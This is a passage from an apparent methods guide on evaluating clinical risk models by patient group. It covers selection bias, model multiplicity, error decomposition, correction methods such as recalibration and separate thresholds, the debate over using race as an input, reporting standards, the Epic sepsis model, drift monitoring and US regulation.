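A model can be calibrated in the data and wrong for the patients it is meant for. Pfohl and colleagues simulated this by keeping records at different rates. In one version, they kept 80% of patients without the event in both groups, but 50% of patients with the event in one group and 25% in the other. The table applies these rates to two groups in which 20% of patients have the event:

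| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True events | 200 | 200 |
| Events in the data | 100 | 50 |
| Patients without the event in the data | 640 | 640 |
| Event rate in the data | 13.5% | 7.2% |

A model that fits these data perfectly predicts an average risk of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. It appears perfectly calibrated in both groups when a stratified evaluation uses the same data, but it underestimates everyone's risk, and the underestimate is twice as large in the second group.

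Whether a selected dataset misleads depends on why patients are missing. If selection depends only on the model's inputs, the best model remains correct for the full population, though its average performance may change. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model is miscalibrated, and the effect may differ between groups. If selection depends on the outcome and the group together, as in the table, the data contain no sign of the problem. Excluding patients who die within 48 hours selects partly by outcome, as does excluding those who move to another health system before the event.

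Selection can also create a gap. Suppose two groups both have the case mix of group A in the first example of this section, so a perfect model that flags risks above 50% has a sensitivity of 50% in each. If other clinics treat 600 of the second group's 800 low-risk patients, the data omit those patients and their 30 events. The model then flags 60 of the 90 recorded events, a sensitivity of 67%, and seems to work better for the second group.

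To find these problems, evaluators need outside information, such as insurance claims, death registers or counts of who dropped out at each step, because they cannot find them by analysing the remaining records more carefully.

### When models disagree about the same patient

A measured gap also applies only to the model tested, and another model with similar overall accuracy might have a different gap. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained medical image models in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, only two of 1,000 models were clearly less accurate than the best in their set. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the random start ranged from 1.2% for one type of model classifying blood cells to 50% for one classifying breast ultrasound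 scans.

A finding that models are "equally accurate" partly reflects a test too small to show a difference. In one ultrasound set, accuracy differed by up to 16% between models, which was still within the range of chance. Agreement between models does not prove accuracy either, since every model misread some of the same images in a set. The researchers did not compare patient groups.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for groups in which intensive care models disagree most. He trained a random forest and a simpler logistic regression on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, then compared their AUROCs in 158 patient groups using 50,650 stays from MIMIC-IV and eICU. The difference was clearly more than 0.05 in nine groups. Eight of these were groups of patients with heart diagnoses, but only the broadest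 of the eight, with 3,386 stays, had enough data for a reliable result.

However, the random forest was more accurate overall. Its AUROC was 0.802 and the logistic regression's was 0.753, a difference larger than the 0.02 limit Adu Bonsu had set in advance for treating models as comparable. The disagreement about heart patients may therefore mostly reflect the logistic regression's lower accuracy. Both models underestimated risk in the tenth of heart patients they rated at highest risk. The random forest predicted that 45% of its top tenth would die, and 54% did. The logistic regression predicted 25%, and 40% did.

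The ranking of groups in the test data was also unstable. It had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the differences in a separate part of the data, and no group met the study's full rule for high priority. When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, at least one pair differed by more than the limit in 67 of the 158 groups, so the result depends heavily on which models an evaluator compares.

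Neither study shows that equally accurate models disagree more about disadvantaged patients. An evaluator can test this for a given model by retraining it several times from different random starts and recalculating each gap between patient groups. If a gap changes direction between runs, a report based on one run makes it look more certain than it is.

### Why averages are not the answer

Evaluators should still report results by group, because treatment, selection and wrong labels distort overall results too, and an average hides whom they affect. Health care cost looked like a good stand-in for health by the usual measures of overall prediction quality. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with using cost by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary stratified results.

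The opposite mistake is to dismiss every gap as a result of differences between the patients. Evaluators can shrink most gaps by holding enough characteristics constant, but some of those characteristics may result from unequal care. For this reason, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues matched patients on only a few variables and left out ones such as past use of health care. Even a gap that comes from differences between the patients can harm them, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued about missed disease on chest X-rays.

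The evaluator therefore has to state the assumptions under which a gap would not reflect a fault in the model, and check those that the data can test. The hypothetical mortality model from the opening section, for example, flagged 80% of deaths in its larger group and 60% in its smaller one. Case mix could produce that gap, but the model also predicted 140 deaths in the smaller group, where 200 patients died. If the predicted risks were correct, the number of deaths would rarely exceed about 165, so case mix alone is not enough to explain the results.

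Wrong labels are also unlikely, because hospitals seldom misrecord a death on the ward. The remaining explanations are missing or inaccurate inputs, differences in risk between patients with the same inputs, and worse treatment. The evaluator can compare how complete the two groups' records are and check whether patients with the same predicted risk received the same care.

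## Correcting a confirmed difference

After ruling out chance, case mix and differences in treatment, evaluators can try to correct the gap that remains. The correction has to match the cause:

| Cause | Typical sign | Correction that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients from the group | The group's error keeps falling as the training data grow | More patients from that group |
| A model too simple for the group | A more flexible model does better with the same inputs | A more flexible model |
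| Noisy inputs or a missing predictor | The group's error levels off, whatever the model | Better measurements or a new input |
| A bad label | The model fits its label but not another measure of health | A different label |
| Risks too low or too high | Good ranking, poor calibration | Recalibration |
| A misplaced threshold | Good calibration, but too many missed cases or false alarms for the decision | A different threshold |

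### Bias, variance and noise

The first three causes correspond to three kinds of error, which Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used to split a performance gap into parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias is the error that comes from the type of model, when its typical prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of patients, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. For each group:

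expected error = noise + bias + variance

The gap between two groups is therefore the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance.

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have the event. In group A, a blood test divides patients into two equal halves with risks of 5% and 35%. Staff rarely order the test in group B, so the best possible prediction for everyone there is 20%. The model's predictions for group A are right on average and vary by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one training sample to another. For group B, they are 10 points too low on average and vary by 10 points. Measured as squared error, the parts are:

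| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1375 | 0.1600 | 0.0225 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| Expected error | 0.1400 | 0.1800 | 0.0400 |

Recording the blood test in group B could remove more than half of this gap. Training on many more group B patients would reduce only the variance, which accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

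The same split works for the share of deaths a model misses, but its parts are then weighted. Variance can reduce this error, because a model trained on an unusual sample may be right about a patient whom that type of model usually gets wrong.

Variance is the easiest part of the difference to measure, because evaluators can retrain the model on redrawn samples and record how much its predictions change. Noise and bias are hard to separate when a model has many inputs, but noise is the same for any two models with the same inputs, so comparing the models shows which has more bias in a group. This method cannot detect wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues did not consider.

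### Learning curves

A learning curve shows whether more patients would help. Evaluators train the model on larger and larger random parts of the data, measure each group's error on held-back patients, and fit a curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients from the group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the level it would approach with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any remaining bias.

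Suppose a model's error in each group is αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training patients from that group. Let α be 2 and β be 0.5 in both groups, and let δ be 0.10 in group A and 0.12 in group B. With 25,600 training patients from group A and 400 from group B, the error is about 0.11 in group A and 0.22 in group B. Increasing group B to 6,400 patients would reduce its error to about 0.145 and shrink the gap from about 0.11 to 0.03. If both groups kept growing, the gap would approach 0.02, the difference between their values of δ.

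Chen and colleagues first tried this on US census records, using a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. The model missed different shares of high earners among men and women, and this difference fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied a difference of about 4 points with unlimited data. For false positives, they implied a difference of about 8 points, which the full dataset already showed (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women). More data would therefore narrow the difference in missed high earners but not the difference in false positives. These estimates are rough because δ is hard to estimate from the sample sizes researchers usually have.

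They also predicted deaths in intensive care, using the same MIMIC-III patients as the 2019 study of clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error and patients in the "other" category had the highest, and some of the differences between groups shrank with more training data. To find where a new input might help, the researchers sorted the notes by topic. Error rates ranged across ethnic groups from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. Some of these groups must have been very small, since only about 570 of all the patients were Asian, so the extreme rates may be largely due to chance. The result is still useful because it suggests collecting more detail about cancer before collecting more data of every kind.

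### Training methods meant to help the worst-served group

Collecting data is slow and expensive, so many researchers change the training instead. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested four such changes against ordinary training on all the data:

- training a separate model for each group;
- drawing equal numbers of patients from each group during training;
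- training many versions and choosing the one that does best for its worst-served group;
- distributionally robust optimisation, in which the program keeps giving more weight to whichever group currently has the worst results.

The comparison of methods covered five prediction tasks. Three used records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two predicted death in intensive care, using 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,680 from eICU. Patients were grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

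With few exceptions, no alternative beat ordinary training, overall or for any single group. For the Stanford mortality model, equal sampling reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Separate models improved calibration for patients under 45, and the robust method improved it for those aged 75 to 90. But when applied to age groups, the robust method worsened calibration and AUROC for other patients, especially younger ones. No alternative helped with readmission or either intensive care task. The study made many comparisons, so chance could explain some of the exceptions.

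The robust method also has trouble identifying the worst-served group. It usually compares groups by average training error, which in the Stanford data mostly followed the death rate, so it gave extra weight to groups with high death rates even if the model ranked their patients' risk well. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting for the death rate and comparing groups by AUROC instead, but neither version did better than ordinary training.

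The study could have missed moderate benefits for small groups. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 160 died, and only a quarter of the patients were in the test set. The researchers note that their datasets were large and their models flexible, so the methods might help more with small datasets or simpler models. They conclude that improving results for a particular group probably requires more patients from that group or new inputs that reduce noise.

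### A prostate cancer model that did improve

Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) got a better result from similar methods in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models*. They trained models to predict survival after prostate removal, using data on 418,968 patients in a US cancer registry, 78.5% of them white and 13.2% Black. Race was not an input. One corrected model had a penalty for giving groups different average risks, and another used the robust method.

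The concordance index in the table counts only pairs with one patient from the group and one from outside it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| | Ordinary training | Penalty for unequal average risk | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance, Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Concordance, white | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
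| Brier score, Black | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.197 |
| Brier score, white | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.299 |
| Brier score, Hispanic | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.206 |
| Brier score, Asian | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.244 |
| Brier score, all patients | 0.287 | 0.286 | 0.287 |

The ordinarily trained model underestimated Black patients' risk of death, especially among those it rated as high risk. The robust method nearly halved their Brier score, but it made the score worse for white and Asian patients. The penalty also worsened the score for Hispanic patients. Survival differed between the groups, so pushing their average predicted risks together was bound to cause errors for at least one group.

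All three models performed poorly in absolute terms. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.25, which is better than any of the three achieved overall. Their predicted chances of survival were also off by more than 40 percentage points on average. The improvement for Black patients therefore came partly from fixing a badly calibrated model, which simple recalibration might also have done. The change in concordance is smaller but easier to trust.

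Several differences could explain why the methods helped here and not in the hospital study. The registry had 55,275 Black patients, nearly seven times as many as the Stanford data, so weighting them more heavily gave the model much more to learn from. The Stanford models had race as an input and could already adjust for it, while the prostate model could not. Pfohl and colleagues compared every method with a carefully tuned ordinary model and tested them on patients held back from training. Do and colleagues used one fixed design, and their results table lists the whole cohort, so the scores seem to include patients the models were trained on. Nobody has yet tested their models on outside data. Neither balanced samples nor separate models for each race helped in an earlier study of survival after the same operation.

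### Recalibration by group

When a model ranks a group's patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, evaluators can correct the estimates without retraining. In the invented mortality example, the model predicted 140 deaths among the 2,000 patients in group B, but 200 died, so its average prediction was 7% and the death rate was 10%. Adding about 0.4 to the log-odds of every prediction in group B raises 7% to 10% and 15% to 21%. If the threshold stays at 20%, the model now also flags patients whose original estimates were between about 14% and 20%, which identifies more of the patients who die but also raises more false alarms.

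Recalibration leaves the order of patients within group B unchanged, so it cannot help the model distinguish those who will die from those who will survive. It moves the whole group up or down in the ranking relative to other groups, which matters for a programme with limited places. Recalibration also needs enough deaths. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is accurate to within about 14% with 200 deaths, but only to within about 44% with 20.

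Recalibrating a model for each group requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the model, which is a problem if race is missing or inconsistent in the records. Recalibration also cannot correct a badly chosen label. The score used to select patients for extra care was already well calibrated to spending, which was the wrong outcome.

Better calibration can come with larger gaps in error rates, as it often did when Roy and colleagues adjusted synthetic patients' predictions by insurance group.

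### Separate thresholds

A lower threshold for the group with more missed cases can equalise sensitivity. Suppose group B's threshold is lowered until the model catches 160 of its 200 deaths, the same 80% as in group A, and that this raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 24%:

| Group B | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 120 | 160 |
| False alarms | 180 | 432 |
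| Positive predictive value | 40% | 27% |
| Net benefit, at the original 20% trade-off | 0.0375 | 0.0260 |

The correction closes the gap in sensitivity but adds about six false alarms for each additional death correctly predicted. A 20% threshold means that doctors accept up to four false alarms per death predicted, so by that standard the correction leaves group B worse off.

It is usually better to recalibrate the model first and keep one threshold for all groups. Patients with the same true risk then get the same response, though sensitivity may still differ between groups because of case mix. Separate thresholds make sense when the balance of benefit and harm differs between groups, for example if treatment works better or a false alarm does more harm in one of them.

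### Closing a gap by making the model worse

The easiest way to equalise sensitivity is to lower it in the group where it is higher. If staff ignored a random quarter of the flags in group A, the model's sensitivity there would fall from 80% to 60%, the same as in group B. This would close the gap, but the total number of missed deaths would rise from 240 to 400, and nobody in group B would benefit.

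Some correction methods equalise error rates between groups by making predictions worse. One well-known technique replaces some predictions at random, which Chen and colleagues call unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as severity scoring. They also proved that if noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise expected errors only by adding bias or variance beyond that of the best possible model.

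Training with such a rule can have the same effect less visibly. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it often fails to improve the model for any group, and can worsen calibration for every group, including the one it was meant to help. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) studies the problem in image classifiers, using the same split into bias, variance and noise. In a clinical example, the weighting that Al Noman and colleagues tried on MIMIC-IV patients nearly eliminated false alarms but missed many more deaths. To detect this, evaluators need each group's results before and after the correction, not just the size of the gap.

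### Race as an input

Adding race to a model can reduce noise if patients of different races have different risks even when their other inputs are the same. Whether a clinical model should use race is one of the most disputed questions in this field.

The economist Charles Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of a model harms patients of every race. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, and two-thirds of patients belong to one racial group and one-third to another. For patients with one set of test results, the risk is 6% in the larger group and 12% in the smaller one. A model without race predicts 8% for all of them, so the smaller group misses a treatment it needs. For patients with another set of results, the risks are 9% and 15%. The model predicts 11% for all of them, so the larger group gets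 a treatment it would be better off without. In Manski's formal argument, an extra predictor can never make the best achievable decisions worse, and it improves them whenever it changes the best treatment for someone.

He also answers the usual objections to using race as a predictor. He argues that race can help predict disease even though it is a social category, just as a family history of breast cancer is useful whether it reflects shared genes or a shared environment. He adds that a predictor does not have to cause the disease. Some patients may take offence, but he knows of no research on how many would still object if the health benefit were large.

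The argument for removing race terms begins with their effects in practice. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones reviewed tools in several specialties in 2020 and warned that many of them may steer attention and resources towards white patients. In the best-known example, laboratories use creatinine, age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and a lower estimate means worse function. The older equations raised the estimate by 16% to 21% for Black patients, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21 and could not yet start.

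Manski's proof assumes that the risks for each race are accurate, that clinicians choose what is best for each patient, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. The last assumption fails here because donated kidneys are scarce, so an error that delays one patient moves another ahead. A race term can also reproduce past patterns of care if the label records what staff did rather than what patients needed. When Licoppe and colleagues added race to a model of hospital admission, the predicted chance of admission fell for Black and Hispanic patients, whom the hospital had admitted less often.

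When the label is sound, removing ethnicity can make a model less useful to some patients. Leaving it out of the UK Biobank diabetes model led to underestimates of Asian people's risk and reduced the model's benefit to them. For very small groups, however, adding ethnicity can make predictions less certain, as Riley and colleagues found for kidney injury. The evidence does not support one rule for all tools. Evaluators can build the model with and without ethnicity and compare the results in each group, using a label that does not depend on past treatment.

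*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools.

Kidney care has changed most. A national task force recommended an equation without race in 2021, and the US transplant network later required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* summarises a study in which more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. This is evidence that restoring lost time helped, but it doesn't show that the new equation is more accurate.

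In October 2024 the network also removed race from the score that predicts how long a donor's kidney will last. After six months, scores for Black donors' kidneys had changed as expected, according to *Six-Month Monitoring Shows Expected Progress After KDPI Policy Change* from HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants.

Adoption is incomplete even for kidney function. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

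KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* found in 2021 that race had become optional in the standard US heart disease risk calculator. The Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY reports that the American Heart Association has since removed it, and that obstetricians are no longer supposed to use race to estimate the risk of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. In *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of Lung Function Testing*, the American Thoracic Society urges clinicians to adopt race-neutral reference values for lung tests. According to Oza, dozens of other tools still use race.

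### Evaluating again after a correction

Every correction produces a new model, so the old evaluation results no longer apply. Evaluators should repeat the stratified evaluation on patients whose data they did not use to make the correction. They should include groups that the correction was not aimed at, since a change that helps one racial group can harm an age group.

Evaluators also need several measures. The robust method improved the prostate model's ranking for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but worsened its Brier score for Asian patients. For every group, before and after the correction, evaluators should report at least calibration, AUROC, and sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold staff will use.

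## Reporting the results and repeating the evaluation in use

Once evaluators have a final model, corrected or not, they report how it performs in each group. The report should show which gaps are established, which are still uncertain, and how many events each figure is based on.

### A model report table

This table covers the invented mortality model at a threshold of 20%. Brackets give 95% intervals.

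| Group | Patients | Deaths | Patients left out for incomplete laboratory results | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed/predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 800 of 8,800 (9%) | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) | 80% (77–83%) | 10.0% (9.3–10.7%) | 0.93 (0.87–0.99) |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 700 of 2,700 (26%) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 60% (53–67%) | 10.0% (8.7–11.5%) | 1.43 (1.25–1.63) |

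A full table would also have a row for patients whose group is unknown and a row for all patients. The deaths column shows how much evidence supports the sensitivity and AUROC, and the number of survivors (patients minus deaths) shows how much supports the false-positive rate. The missing-data column shows that group B's results describe only the three-quarters of its patients with complete records. If evaluators keep incomplete records in the analysis, this column should give the share of patients who lack an important input.

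The AUROC here is calculated from the flag alone, as in the opening section, but a real report would calculate it from the predicted risks. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate must be calculated at the threshold staff will use. Readers can calculate the positive predictive value from these columns. The last column summarises calibration, and each group also needs a calibration plot.

Below the table, evaluators should give the interval for each important gap, here 13 to 27 points for sensitivity.

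Published tables often give much less. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* has a table headed "Fairness analysis" for 50,949 patients in eICU. It lists each group's size, event rate and AUROC, and the only demographic attributes are sex and age. AUROC was 0.841 for women and 0.848 for men. That difference is too small to matter much, but the table gives no sensitivity or calibration, so readers cannot tell whether the model misses more events in women.

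### What the text beside the table must state

The text should define the groups and state who recorded each patient's group, when they recorded it, which categories the evaluators merged, and how many patients had no recorded group. Documentation that follows the STANDING Together recommendations supplies most of this information.

The evaluation report should also define the label and explain how staff established it. One sentence is enough for death in hospital. A sepsis label based on blood cultures and antibiotic orders needs a longer explanation because it misses patients with sepsis whom nobody tested, and the evaluators should state whether testing differed between groups.

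The text should name the comparisons that the data cannot settle. Suppose the interval for a gap in sensitivity runs from roughly 0 to 40 points, and the evaluators decided in advance that a gap of 10 points matters. They should write that the gap could be negligible or four times that size, not that there was "no significant difference". They should also report how many comparisons they made and which ones they chose before seeing the results.

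### What the TRIPOD+AI guideline asks for

TRIPOD is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 version with one that also covers machine learning. They surveyed researchers, clinicians, patients and others in two rounds, which 170 and 200 people completed, and settled the final list at a meeting. It has 27 main items, and several concern patient groups:

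| Part of the paper | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Known health inequalities between groups |
| Data | How representative the data are, and whether data checks were similar across groups |
| Outcome | Whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across groups |
| Methods | Any steps taken to make the model fair, and any recalibration for particular groups |
| Participants | Numbers of patients and events, missing data, and differences between key demographic groups |
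| Performance | Estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| Discussion | Fairness, and the effects of an unrepresentative sample |

The guideline sets a minimum for reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Researchers choose the "key subgroups", so reporting AUROC by sex and age could satisfy the performance item. The separate checklist for abstracts includes performance estimates with confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups, so someone who reads only the abstract may see only average performance.

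### How far practice falls short

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers from prominent journals, 23 on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of the papers evaluated fairness metrics, which are formal criteria such as equalized odds.

Rountree and colleagues do note that comparing performance across groups, for example AUROC by sex or race, was "somewhat common", but that researchers rarely discussed what the differences implied. They searched for papers in November 2023, five months before TRIPOD+AI appeared, so the review cannot show whether the guideline has changed anything.

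They blame a lack of diverse data and a lack of clear advice on which metrics to use. Missing data explains many cases, since 21 of the 45 papers had no data on race or ethnicity, but it does not explain all of them. One heart disease study used over nine million patient records. More than 85% of the patients were white or had no recorded ethnicity, but even a 5% minority would be over 450,000 people.

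Hospitals can also check models on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in which 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, those in a health system and those that built their own models were more likely to run these tests. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients.

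A later federal brief gives higher figures. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 74% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had checked at least some of them for bias. The difference is probably mostly one of definition, because the brief also separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only a few:

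| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

The rise from 44% to 57% is encouraging, but one person answered for each hospital, about half of the hospitals did not reply, and 21% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. A hospital that compared only the AUROC for men and women could give the same answer as one that did a full stratified evaluation. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks.

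### Why one evaluation is not enough: the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged were sepsis cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined this result with later ones and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

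The model's AUROC again varied widely around the average, from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72 across nine other hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illness in sicker patients. If so, the model would also tend to do worse for any patient group within a hospital that has higher rates of these conditions.

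Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the meta-analysis mostly covered its older models and that hospitals can adjust the current sepsis model to their own patients. Results for the second version partly support this. Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. Each system had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study did not measure its performance without adjustment.

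The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught a much smaller share of its cases.

There is little evidence on performance by group. Wong and colleagues compared the second version's AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance tracked how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures. But they did not report each group's sensitivity at the alert threshold, which matters most for a sepsis alert. Some groups were also small. Michigan had only 32 sepsis cases among Asian patients, so the AUROC estimate for them was uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

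The study also left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour before the patient had a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score then. This removed 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the site. If one group waits longer for blood tests, the model lacks a reliable score for more patients in that group, and an evaluation that excludes those patients would miss the problem.

Results depend on the unit of analysis. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. A report table should therefore state whether its rows count patients or predictions, particularly if some groups stay longer and receive more scores.

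### How gaps change over time

A model can also drift within the same hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.57 million operations. They kept one copy of each model unchanged and used a program to recalibrate the other whenever its overall calibration got worse.

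| Model | Accuracy gap between men and women, unchanged copy | Accuracy gap, recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed, but only because calibration for men got worse. Recalibration fixed the men's predictions and brought the gap back. Men made up 91% of the patients, so a program that evaluates all patients together mostly corrects errors in men's predictions.

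Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and accuracy depends partly on how common an outcome is, so some of the changes may not come from faults in the models. Even so, an update that improves the average can leave a gap unchanged or widen it, so routine updates need the same repeat evaluation as deliberate corrections.

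### Monitoring each group after launch

Between full evaluations, a hospital can track each group's results on a control chart. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up small shortfalls until they pass a limit. Suppose group B has 50 deaths each quarter and the model usually flags 60% of them. The hospital ignores shortfalls of up to 5 points, adds up the rest, and investigates when the total passes 25 points:

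| Quarter | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity | Shortfall beyond 5 points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 of 50 | 62% | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 of 50 | 56% | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 7 | 19 |
| 6 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 7 | 26 (alarm) |

The total never falls below zero, so earlier good quarters cannot offset a later decline. Four low quarters in a row are enough to rule out chance here, though no single one is. The drawback is that the alarm comes a year after sensitivity first dropped.

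*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a test of such a chart on a model that reads mammograms. The researchers added more images from two groups for whom the model worked poorly, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women and women aged 80 and over. The chart detected the fall in sensitivity quickly, with few false alarms. Sensitivity fell because the mix of patients had changed, not the model. Someone who gets such an alarm needs the results for each group to tell which of the two has changed.

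False alarms become more likely as the number of groups grows. A hospital that tests ten groups every quarter at the 5% level makes 40 tests a year, with an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. With 50 deaths a quarter, the smallest drop that the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 20 points without a correction for multiple testing and about 28 points with one.

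*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same trade-off from simulated 30-day monitoring of changes in a model's input data. The simulation used census records on income, so the exact rates do not carry over to hospitals. A hospital should set its alarm limits using its own data, as Roy and colleagues advise.

Fixed limits also cause false alarms in small groups. The documentation template *SMART* includes a sample plan that schedules a review of calibration and AUROC by group every quarter, and a new validation if AUROC falls below 0.72. If a hospital applied that limit to a group with 20 events a quarter and a true AUROC of 0.80, chance alone would trigger a new validation in about one quarter in 18. A hospital could pool data from several quarters for small groups.

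A model's measured performance for a group may also fall because the model is helping those patients, since clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the event (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*).

### The rules as of December 2026

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress set four criteria for the exemption in 2016, and that software that analyses medical images, for example, does not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the criteria with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that offers a single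 recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An exempt model reaches hospitals without FDA review, so the developer or the hospital has to make sure that someone evaluates it by patient group.

A second set of rules concerns disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies health record software. Under its revised requirements for decision support, published in January 2024, developers who supplied predictive tools with certified software had to provide a "model card" of facts about each tool, including how they had tested its validity and fairness (ONC, 2024).

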